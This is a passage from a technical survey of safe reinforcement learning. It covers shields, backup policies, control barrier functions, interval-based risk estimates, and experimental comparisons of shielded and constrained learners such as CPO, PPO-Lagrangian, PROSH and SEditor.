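One wrongly permitted action matters more when the learner seeks reward than when it chooses at random, because dangerous actions such as shortcuts often earn more than safe ones. If the wrongly permitted action is the most rewarding one in its state, training will steer the learner towards it. The figure of 0.18 may be too low for a similar reason. A designer who uses the same estimates to search for a rewarding policy will tend to pick actions whose risk is underestimated.

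Research on learning from recorded data measures how well the data cover a policy. For each state-action pair, *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) divides the share of time the policy spends there by the pair's share of the data. The largest of these ratios is the policy's coverage number. A policy that spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 5% of the data has a ratio of 2 for that pair, while one that spends 50% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the data has a ratio of 500.

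To find one good policy, the data only have to cover the best policy well. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to that policy's coverage number. Covering all policies is much harder. *A Tutorial* (2025) gives the example of Go, where almost every state-action pair can be reached by some policy.

For methods that first estimate the transition probabilities, estimating the value of every policy accurately takes about S times as much data as estimating the values of policies close to the best one, where S is the number of states (Yin and Wang, 2021, *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*).

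The same factor of S appears when an agent explores without seeing a reward and must then be ready for any reward it is given. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that this takes at least on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes, for A actions, H steps per episode and a permitted error of ε. That is about S times as many as for one known reward. The factor disappears if the reward comes from a list of moderate size that the designer knows in advance, so preparing for ten possible tasks takes far fewer episodes than preparing for any task.

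These theorems are about reward, so applying them to shields is an inference. To check a given table, a designer only needs to know the risk of the most harmful policy it permits. This problem has a single known goal, so it doesn't carry the extra factor of S. But the data must cover that policy, which records of safe behaviour don't. If the designer also uses the data to choose among many tables, the estimates must be accurate for the most harmful policy each table permits, and the extra factor may return.

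A single policy also loses some of its advantage if the learner has to collect its own data. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that covering only the best policy isn't enough in that case, since a learner can't direct its exploration toward a policy it hasn't found yet.

### Why zero risk can take less data

When no risk is allowed, learning the whole set of safe actions can be easier than learning one good policy. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that receives a damage signal whenever something goes wrong. The algorithm starts by permitting every action, then deletes an action if trying it causes damage or leads to a state with no permitted actions left. This is the deletion algorithm for zero-risk shields, run on observed transitions instead of a model.

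It needs relatively little data because a single accident proves that an action is unsafe. The algorithm doesn't have to estimate how likely the accident was, and it never deletes a safe action. Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of samples until it has found every unsafe action is at most

(L + 1) (SA/ρ) log(SA + 1),

where ρ is the smallest transition probability above zero and L is the longest delay, in steps, before an unsafe action can cause damage. With 1,000 state-action pairs, ρ = 0.05 and L = 5, the bound is about 830,000. For comparison, they cite a requirement of about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples for a near-optimal policy. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is a billion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

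The drawback is that the agent learns by having accidents. If an action causes damage once in 100 tries, the agent needs 100 tries on average to discover that it is unsafe, and the table remains unsound until the algorithm has deleted the last unsafe action. The bound also assumes a simulator in which the algorithm can try any action in any state. Someone who doesn't know ρ and L can't use it to tell when the table is finished.

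When the risk limit is above zero, one accident does not prove that an action is too risky. For single decisions, Castellano and colleagues test each action's accident rate statistically, which takes more tries and may discard some safe actions. The coverage problem is therefore most serious for shields that allow some risk.

### Growing a set from one backup policy

A designer who has one safe policy can use it to build a set of safe actions without exploring the whole environment. The set includes any action after which this backup policy could still take over safely.

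Let R be the set of recoverable states, from which the backup policy never reaches a bad state, whatever the environment does. In each state of R, the shield permits exactly the actions after which every possible next state is also in R.

This set is sound for a zero-risk requirement, by the same induction over steps as for the winning region: R contains no bad states, and every permitted action keeps the agent in R. The shield permits at least one action in every state of R, because the backup's action can lead only to states in R. If it could lead outside R, the backup could go on to reach a bad state.

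R is usually smaller than the winning region, because some states may be safe only under a different policy. In the hot-water tank, the largest safe set allows the agent to open the valve at up to 93 litres. If the backup policy always keeps an open valve open for ten seconds, the level could rise by 20 litres, so a shield built from this backup blocks opening the valve above 79 litres. The agent could close the valve sooner, but the shield is based only on what the backup policy would do.

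Relying on a single backup policy reduces how much the designer has to learn about the environment. The shield has to predict the result of one step of the learner's action and then the behaviour of the backup, so the data have to cover the backup's paths rather than those of every policy. If the backup is simple, such as braking to a halt, engineers may already understand it well.

Any policy that is safe without risk can be used to build a set of safe actions that includes its own, so one safe policy and a set of safe actions are not strict alternatives. Policies learned by constrained reinforcement learning typically can't be used this way, because their guarantee covers only average cost from the usual starting states, while a backup has to be safe from every state in which it might take over. If a shield instead permits any action after which the backup's risk stays below a threshold,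 small risks can add up over a run, as they do with other threshold shields.

Using several backup controllers gives a larger safe set than using one. If a car can either brake or swerve, the shield can permit any action after which at least one of these manoeuvres is safe. The induction still works because in every state in the combined region, at least one backup has an action that keeps the system there. *SafeSpace* (2026) similarly combines safe sets from backup controllers to make shields less restrictive.

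### Checking the backup at every step

Designers rarely compute R in advance for robots and vehicles with continuous states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) checks each proposed action while the agent runs. The shield simulates the action, followed by up to N steps of the backup policy. It permits the action if the simulated run stays safe and reaches a region in which the backup policy can keep the system safe indefinitely. For example, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the region consists of states in which the car is stationary, the shield permits an action only if the car would still have enough room to stop afterwards.

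Krasowski (2024) explains in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles* that such online checks suit vehicles because they only have to find safe actions for the current situation. Verifying a policy in advance means considering every traffic situation that could occur, and repeating the work after every policy update.

Predictive safety filters, such as the one Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used, plan a backup as they run instead of fixing a backup policy in advance. At each step, the filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) searches for any sequence of actions that leads safely to a known safe region. It can find a swerve where braking would fail, so it can permit more actions than a fixed backup policy with the same time horizon and safe region. Solving this optimisation problem takes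 more computation than simulating a fixed backup policy. If the filter finds no new plan, it follows the rest of its previous one.

Control barrier functions replace the look-ahead with a single condition on the next step. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or higher in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then limits how fast h can fall. In a simple version, h may fall by at most 20% per step. If h is the distance to a wall and the robot is 10 metres away, it must be at least 8 metres away after the next step, so it can approach the wall but never hit it.

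The difficulty is finding a function for which the robot can always meet the condition. Distance alone doesn't work for a fast car with weak brakes, because the car may be unable to slow down enough. Backup control barrier functions solve this problem by defining the safe set through a backup policy. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) compares these sets with those from other methods and finds that a good backup policy can bring the set close to the largest safe set in many practical problems. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies the approach to an F-16 jet, with a fail-safe manoeuvre as the backup.

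A poor backup policy gives a small safe set, which recent work tries to enlarge. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) looks for a better combination of backup policy and initial safe region. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) enlarges the set during operation by storing parts of earlier backup trajectories.

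All these checks rely on a model of how the system moves. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that small deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

### A backup policy with learned dynamics

A shield can also account for uncertainty in the model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) assumes that the designer has a backup policy and a region where that policy is safe, but doesn't fully know the system's dynamics. The method learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, statistical models that give an uncertainty range with each prediction.

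The shield predicts a range of possible states for each step of the learner's action and the backup that follows. It permits the action if all the ranges lie within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the backup's safe region. The ranges are wider where data are scarce, so the shield is stricter in unfamiliar situations.

Each check has a small permitted probability of error, and these probabilities add up over a run. The theorem assumes that the uncertainty ranges are well calibrated and that the predictions are approximately normally distributed. Early in training, the calibration was imperfect and some violations occurred. At the end of training, Goodall recorded no violations in any of ten simulated tasks.

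In one of these tasks, a one-legged robot called Hopper had to hop forward without falling. The shield overrode the learner at every step, so the backup policy made every decision. The robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but the region Goodall could verify for this backup was too small, and the set of safe actions had in practice shrunk to a single policy.

### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

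Shields that compute risks from an MDP need transition probabilities, and an estimate from data may be wrong. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. They count what happens during training and compare three ways to turn the counts into a model:

- **MAP**, or maximum a posteriori estimation, gives a single number for each probability. It is the observed frequency, adjusted towards equal probabilities when data are scarce.
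- **PAC**, short for "probably approximately correct", gives intervals that all contain the true probabilities with a stated overall confidence.
- **LUI**, or linearly updating intervals, starts with a guessed interval for each probability and moves its ends as data arrive. The intervals narrow quickly, but they carry no guarantee for a finite amount of data.

Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, and the bad one occurred in 10 of 100 tries. With the settings that Brorholt and colleagues use, MAP estimates the probability of the bad outcome as 0.16. LUI gives an interval of 0.09 to 0.18 if the initial interval was 0.01 to 0.99. If the model has 1,000 uncertain transitions and the overall confidence is 90%, a PAC interval extends about 0.22 on either side of its estimate.

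When an action's risk is known only as an interval, a robust shield uses the upper bound (the worst case) to decide whether to allow the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower bound (the best case). If the risk is between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one permits it.

### Limits that hold for the true environment

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), adds probability intervals to the risk-budget shield described earlier. The agent still assigns a risk budget to each possible next state, but the average of these budgets must now stay within the current budget for every set of probabilities that the intervals allow.

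Suppose the agent's probability of reaching a bad state must be at most 0.1. One action leads to a bad state with a probability between 0.05 and 0.12, and another carries no risk. Always taking the risky action would exceed the limit if its true probability were 0.12. The shield therefore lets the agent take it with a probability of at most 0.1/0.12, or about 0.83, and requires the safe action the rest of the time.

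The method accounts for errors across the whole table by making each interval more reliable. For 95% overall confidence with 200 unknown probabilities, each interval may be wrong with probability 0.05/200 = 0.00025, so the probability that any of them is wrong is at most 0.05. For a policy that depends on only 20 of the probabilities, each interval could be wrong with probability 0.0025. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, each of the 200 intervals needs about 35% more samples than each of the 20 to reach the same width. Since there are ten times as many intervals, the whole table needs about 13 times as much data as the single policy.

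If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that the shield permits meets the risk limit in the real environment, during and after training. The shield also permits every policy that is safe for all probabilities within the intervals. As more data narrow the intervals, the highest reward among permitted policies therefore approaches the highest reward among safe policies.

Data alone can't show that a transition is impossible, because a rare event may not have occurred yet. If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the method needs a minimum probability for every possible transition. With a minimum of 0.05, the designer can rule out further outcomes once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed outcomes add up to more than 0.95.

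Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. The robust shields met the safety threshold throughout. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often failed to meet the threshold with small or moderate samples, though its reward was often high. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet the threshold.

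The measured safety rates are rough, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes and each result averages only three training runs. The proof is stronger evidence for the robust shields than these tests are. The samples also came from a simulator that could try every action in every state, so they did not have to be collected safely.

### When a cautious shield stops exploration

An agent that has to collect its data in the real environment may never get enough for the shield to allow more actions. If the agent has never tried an action, the interval for that action's risk is wide, so a robust shield blocks it. The agent then gets no data on the action, so the interval stays wide and the shield keeps blocking it, even if the action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues point out that the shield can't distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one the agent has hardly tried.

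Their solution is to let exploration bypass the shield. On 5% of steps, the agent picks at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks. When they limited these random choices to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new after the shield had found one acceptable route. This made little difference where the first route was good enough, but in two of the five environments it kept the agent from finding better ones.

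Exploring outside the shield also gives up soundness during training. The first shield offers little protection anyway. Because it has no data, nearly every action looks too dangerous, and it falls back on the actions that look least risky. In most environments, the shield rarely needed this fallback after one or two updates, except with PAC intervals, which sometimes remained too wide.

Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times. By default, they used a robust shield with LUI intervals and a 5% threshold on the risk over the next 100 steps. In a task where the agent visited checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy crashed in about 4% of episodes, compared with 99.2% for an agent without a shield. In an aircraft task, the rate was 8.3%, above the 5% threshold.

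The aircraft result shows how caution can make an agent less safe. The agent found an imperfect route early and collected most of its data there. This made the route look safer than alternatives with wide intervals, so the shield kept the agent on it. An optimistic shield lets the agent try more alternatives and blocks them only once the data show they are dangerous.

The time horizon mattered too. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between two roads that each take 100 steps. One is safe, while the other earns more but may lead to an accident. The table gives the results for different horizons.

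| Steps the shield looks ahead | Unsafe episodes, crossroads | Unsafe episodes, gravity well | Reward, gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the shield permitted the dangerous road, and the learner took it because it gave more reward. Because of that one wrong permission at the start, the learner had accidents as often as an agent without a shield.

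The best frequency for updating the shield varied by task. In a task with a stationary predator, updating every 250 episodes gave a reward of −10.74, and 9.7% of episodes were unsafe. Updating every 1,000 episodes gave a reward of 5.27, and 4.5% were unsafe. Near the gravity well, frequent updates made the agent safer but reduced its reward. The agent's reward often dropped after an update and then recovered.

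### Learning from failures

A designer who has no model and no backup policy can let the shield learn from accidents. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a shield that stores every catastrophic state-action pair in a table and blocks it from then on. The agent never repeats a recorded mistake, and the table never blocks a safe action if the records are correct. Several agents can share the table even if their tasks differ, so after one car in a fleet has an accident, the others can avoid the action that caused it.

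This guarantee is much weaker than soundness, because the shield permits every action that hasn't yet caused a recorded accident. With 500 catastrophic pairs, the agents may have 500 accidents before the table is complete. The method also fails when states are continuous, since an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state.

Another problem is identifying which action caused an accident. If a car skids on ice and hits a tree, the mistake may have been entering the bend too fast several seconds earlier. Blocking only the last action before the crash would not help, because by then every action led to the tree. Shperberg and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent receives a correct label for each action, which they suggest experts or a simulator could supply after an accident. The algorithm by Castellano and colleagues finds the earlier mistakes by deleting actions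 that lead to states with no permitted actions, but it needs repeated visits to a finite set of states.

To cover states the agent has never visited, designers can train a classifier that labels each action as safe or unsafe. A safety critic, like the one in PROSH, instead returns a number, such as the probability of a later accident or how close the agent will come to one. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes shields that let the agent take the learner's action if such a critic rates it as safe enough, and otherwise switch to a policy trained purely for safety.

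A classifier or critic can handle camera images and other inputs for which a table of safe actions can't be computed. But its errors invalidate the induction proof that a zero-risk shield is safe, which requires every permitted action to lead to a state where another safe action is available. A classifier that is right about 99% of its test examples doesn't guarantee this. If it wrongly permits one action, the agent may end up in a state where no action is safe, and the classifier may have seen few examples of such states.

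The errors were independent in the example with 200 pairs, but in practice they are unlikely to be. A network that misjudges one state will often misjudge similar ones, so a learner may find a whole region of dangerous actions that the shield permits. Training also changes which states the learner visits, so the classifier's accuracy on old data may not apply to the new policy.

A trained classifier can even permit an action that has already caused an accident, because it fits a general pattern and may get individual examples wrong. Shperberg and colleagues therefore suggest using the table to block every recorded mistake and the classifier to predict new ones.

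## Experiments that compare shields with constrained policies

Several research groups have run shields and constrained policies on the same tasks. On small problems, shields that were given the environment's dynamics did clearly better than constrained policies. When the shield also had to learn from data, the results were mixed.

### Known dynamics on small problems

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their risk-budget shield with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on six small tasks. They gave the shield the transition probabilities that affect safety, and the shielded agent used ordinary PPO to maximise reward. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had to learn about both reward and danger by trial and error.

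In the media-streaming task, the agent keeps a data buffer from emptying but may use its fast setting for at most half of the 40 steps. In the bomb grids, it looks for a coloured zone that gives a reward of 1. In the bridge grids, it has to get past a stretch of lava, and in Pac-Man it collects coins while avoiding a ghost.

| Task | States | Risk limit | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
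| Small bomb grid | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Large bomb grid | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Bridge grids (two versions) | 400 each | 0.01 | 200,000 each |
| Pac-Man | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

The shielded learner stayed within the risk limit during and after training. On the bomb and bridge grids, it reached the highest possible reward or came very close. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also learned to stay within the limit, but they earned clearly less reward on all six tasks.

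Learning was slightly slower with the shield than with PPO without a safeguard on most tasks, and much slower on the bridge grids, where the shortest route is too risky and the shielded learner had to find another. It still never needed more than 100,000 steps.

The constrained learners seemed to struggle with such strict limits, so the researchers repeated the tests with a limit of 0.5 and longer training. CPO then found the best policy for media streaming and the small bomb grid, though much more slowly than the shielded learner. It didn't converge within a million steps on the large bomb grid or either bridge grid, and PPO-Lagrangian didn't converge on any task.

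### Learned shields on simulated robots

PROSH learns its cost estimates and needs no model, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could test it on six continuous tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of tasks in which simulated robots incur costs for unsafe behaviour. Half Cheetah and Hopper have to move forward fast without breaking a speed limit. Point, a simple robot, and Car, a wheeled one, either circle inside a boundary or drive to a goal past hazards. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 5 or 10.

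The experiments compare PROSH with five other methods. CPO and FOCOPS keep each policy update small, while TD3-Lagrangian and PID-Lagrangian penalize cost. PPO-Sauté adds the remaining cost budget to the state and changes the reward to discourage exceeding that budget.

| Task | Limit | PROSH's cost | PROSH's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 10 | Always within the limit | Above CPO and FOCOPS, similar to PID-Lagrangian |
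| Hopper | 10 | Always within the limit | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS, below PPO-Sauté |
| Point Circle | 10 | Within the limit after a few steps | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS, above PPO-Sauté |
| Car Circle | 10 | Within the limit after a few steps | Very slightly below CPO and FOCOPS, above PPO-Sauté |
| Point Goal | 5 | Within the limit on average, but not reliably | Below CPO and FOCOPS |
| Car Goal | 5 | Within the limit on average, but not reliably | Slightly below CPO and FOCOPS |

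The researchers judged CPO, FOCOPS and TD3-Lagrangian unsafe on all six tasks, and PID-Lagrangian unsafe on all but Half Cheetah. PPO-Sauté was the most consistently safe, but it earned almost no reward on the two goal tasks. Its results show that a learner without a shield can also stay safe during training if it keeps track of its budget, though it often earns much less reward.

Each algorithm ran only three times per task. A typical run of a million steps took about four hours on one processor core and one graphics card.

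### A comparison with tuned algorithms

Sauer (2025), in *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a master's thesis at Saarland University, compared CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with three learned shields:

- **SEditor** trains two policies. One proposes an action that should earn reward, and the other edits it to reduce cost.
- **SPICE** learns a model of the environment and replaces actions that the model predicts will be unsafe within the next five steps.
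- **SPICE-CSC** uses a safety critic. It draws new actions, up to 100 times, until the critic accepts one.

No algorithm received a model in advance. Sauer used four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with better distance sensors and fewer obstacles than in the original versions, and three simpler driving tasks. Each run ended at the first violation, so its expected cost equaled the probability of a violation. The limit on this probability was 0.394 in the navigation tasks, or about a 1 in 2,000 risk at each of 1,000 steps, and 0.01 in the driving tasks.

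The table gives the average number of violations during training over five runs. PPO, which ignores costs, is there for comparison.

| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO | SEditor | SPICE | SPICE-CSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 2,992 | 5,873 | 6,638 | 4,699 | – | – |
| Car Goal 1 | 3,078 | 6,134 | 6,152 | 4,905 | – | – |
| Point Goal 2 | 4,357 | 16,326 | 4,720 | 5,482 | – | – |
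| Point Push 1 | 2,604 | 2,637 | 3,234 | 4,328 | – | – |
| Car racing | 1,439 | 31,280 | 60,529 | 778 | 47 | 353 |
| Obstacle | 1,140 | 61,343 | 61,421 | 2,056 | 29 | 383 |
| Speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CPO, a constrained method, had the fewest violations in all four navigation tasks. SEditor often earned 20 to 30% more reward in these tasks, and almost three times as much on Point Goal 2, with its risk close to the limit. When Sauer tightened the limit on Point Goal 1 to 0.25, both algorithms met it. Only CPO met a limit of 0.1, and its reward fell as the limit became stricter. Neither could solve the task with a limit of 0.01.

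SPICE had very few violations in the simpler tasks but also earned little reward. In car racing, it learned to avoid the obstacle but, like every other algorithm, didn't complete the course. Sauer attributes the low violation counts to practice inside the learned model, which reduces the number of real trials, so the counts don't show how much replacing unsafe actions helped.

In the obstacle task, PPO and PPO-Lagrangian learned to crash as quickly as possible. Every step had a negative reward that depended on the distance to the goal, so a short run that ended in a crash could score better than a long, safe one. CPO reached the goal consistently. SEditor drove safely around the obstacle but stopped near the goal, because the reward provided little incentive to go the rest of the way.

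Sauer also looked more closely at the best of the five policies trained with each algorithm. On Point Goal 1, SEditor's best policy was slightly safer than CPO's, although CPO was safer on average. Sauer concludes that there is "no obvious winner" and that the choice depends on the task, the available knowledge and the guarantees required.

### Shielding whole manoeuvres

A shield can also assess longer manoeuvres, called options, such as driving to the next junction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to estimate the probability that every step of an option will be safe. The shield multiplies the learner's probability for each option by this estimate, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the learner has two equally likely options with safety estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, it chooses them with probabilities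 of 0.9 and 0.1. Dangerous options become rare, but the shield excludes an option only if its estimate is zero, so the restriction is softer than a set of permitted actions.

The experiments compared the shield with a Lagrangian learner that used PPO and the same options. The shield also had correct safety rules and error-free sensors for the four neighbouring cells. One task was a 43-by-43 city grid with a forbidden military zone and, in about half the runs, pedestrians on the shortest route. The other was a 23-by-23 grid in which the agent repeated its previous move with probability 0.3, like a car that can't stop at once.

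Over ten runs, learning the critic during training reduced violations by 83% on the large grid and 80% on the small one, compared with the Lagrangian learner. With a critic trained beforehand, there were almost no violations on the large grid and 99% fewer on the small one. Both kinds of learner found optimal or nearly optimal routes. The critic learned during training gives the fairer comparison, because training one beforehand requires data, and collecting that data on real streets could also cause accidents.

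Another comparison shows that the safety rules alone don't explain the result. A shield that used the same rules but looked only one step ahead had about four times as many violations on the small grid as the option shield that learned during training. On the large grid, the learner with the one-step shield never found the goal. However, this learner chose single moves instead of options, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of looking further ahead from the benefit of using options.

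### What unequal knowledge explains

In the bomb grids, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had to discover the danger by exploring, while the shield's model already included the bombs' locations. The shield's safety during training therefore shows the value of its model, but is little evidence of whether a set of safe actions is better than a single policy.

A fairer comparison would give the constrained method the same model as the shield. The small bomb grid has 81 states and four actions, so the linear program for a constrained MDP would need only 324 variables. If the rewards were also known, solving this program would produce a constrained policy without any trials, and so without any violations during training.

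The case for the shield is stronger in Pac-Man, because the safety model can leave out the coins. A linear program that maximises reward would have to track them. Each coin is either present or collected, so 20 coins would turn 100,000 states into about 100 billion.

Unequal knowledge probably also explains part of Ascari and colleagues' result. Their Lagrangian learner observed its position and whether it was school time, but not the shield's sensor readings for neighbouring cells. Goodall reports that the Gaussian-process shield did better than several other safe-learning methods on continuous tasks, but the shield started with a backup controller and a region where that controller was known to be safe.

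An experiment can also give the constrained policy an advantage. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) gives its PPO-Lagrangian baseline the value of a hidden parameter that affects how the environment behaves. The paper also combines the two approaches by adding a shield to PPO-Lagrangian.

Prior knowledge can't explain why PROSH was safer than every method it was compared with except PPO-Sauté, because PROSH had no model either. It also can't explain the differences in Sauer's results.

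### Different requirements

The risk-budget shield had a limit on risk, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had a limit on expected cost, which can be stricter when a run continues after the first bad step. This difference may have made the constrained learners more cautious and reduced their reward. But it is unlikely to be the main reason for their failures, because most of them remained when the limit was raised to 0.5.

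The other results don't have this problem. PROSH and the methods it was compared with all had limits on cost, and in Sauer's tasks the two requirements were the same because runs ended at the first violation. Ending runs this way also meant that a crash cut off further reward, so maximizing reward encouraged safe driving in the navigation tasks, even with plain PPO. This may be why PPO-Lagrangian did no better than PPO in most of those tasks.

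Hamel-De le Court and colleagues knew of no other method that maximises reward under the nested requirements that SC2 handles, so they had no constrained learner to compare it with. They report only SC2's rewards, with the outer probability set to 0.5 or 0.9. The tests included a Pac-Man task with more than 100,000 states and ran on a laptop processor.

### Task size, training time and tuning

Small grids favour exact shields because a computer can calculate the minimal risk from every state. The constrained learners also had little training time. In the media-streaming task and the small bomb grid, 25,000 training steps at 2,048 steps per update allow only about 12 updates. CPO keeps its updates small, so it was unlikely to find a good policy in so few. With longer training and a looser limit, it succeeded on both tasks but not on the larger bomb grid or the bridges, so short training only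 partly explains its poor results.

PPO-Lagrangian was also at a disadvantage because its multiplier started at 10. On a grid where the goal gives a reward of 1 and a bad state has a cost of 1, any route with a risk above about 9% scores worse than standing still at that multiplier, ignoring discounting. The limit was 0.5, so the multiplier had to fall a long way before the learner would take the risks that the limit allowed. The researchers also suspect that the multiplier adjusted too slowly.

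Methods that learn from experience, including learned shields such as PROSH and SEditor, have an advantage on large continuous tasks. Sauer couldn't run either version of SPICE on Safety Gymnasium. Most of the robots' distance readings were exactly zero, because no object was in range, and the software that SPICE uses to learn its model couldn't handle such data.

Tuning may explain why the results for CPO differ between two studies that both used Safety Gymnasium. In the PROSH experiments, CPO used the default settings of a standard library, while PROSH's learning rates were set for each task. CPO was unsafe on all six tasks. Sauer spent up to about 96 hours tuning each of four algorithms on each navigation task, and CPO then had the fewest violations. The limits, sensors and obstacles also differed, so tuning may not be the only cause. Even so, the PROSH results are only weak evidence that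 a well-tuned constrained learner would be less safe than PROSH.

Sauer's comparison is also uneven. SEditor's networks had three layers of 256 units, while CPO's had two layers of 64, which may explain some of SEditor's higher reward. Sauer didn't tune SPICE because each trial would have taken too long. SEditor also uses a Lagrange multiplier to balance reward against cost, which makes it as much a constrained learner as a shield, so its results can't show whether shields or constrained policies are better.

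None of these experiments changed the reward after training, let a person choose among the permitted actions, or removed an action. They therefore didn't test the main advantages of a set of safe actions over a single safe policy. The table below summarizes the results.

| Study | Requirement | Prior knowledge | Violations | Reward | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, risk-budget shield | Risk of at most 0.001 to 0.05 | Shield: safety dynamics. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian: none | Shield within the limit during and after training; constrained learners learned to respect it | Shield clearly higher on all six tasks | At most 100,000 steps for the shielded learner to converge |
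| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, PROSH | Expected cost of at most 5 or 10 | None | PROSH had occasional small violations; CPO was unsafe on all six tasks | PROSH above CPO on one task, similar on three, below on two | About 4 hours per million steps |
| Sauer, navigation tasks | Risk of at most 0.394 | None | CPO had the fewest during training | SEditor often 20 to 30% higher than the others | 10 million steps per run, plus about 96 hours of tuning per algorithm and task |
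| Sauer, simpler tasks | Risk of at most 0.01 | None | SPICE had the fewest during training | CPO generally higher than SPICE | 5 million steps per run, plus about 60 hours of tuning per tuned algorithm and task |
| Ascari and colleagues | Never enter an occupied or forbidden cell | Both: options. Shield: safety rules and sensors for neighbouring cells | Shield had 80 to 83% fewer during training than the Lagrangian learner when its critic learned online | Both optimal or nearly so | 2 to 8 extra critic updates per decision |
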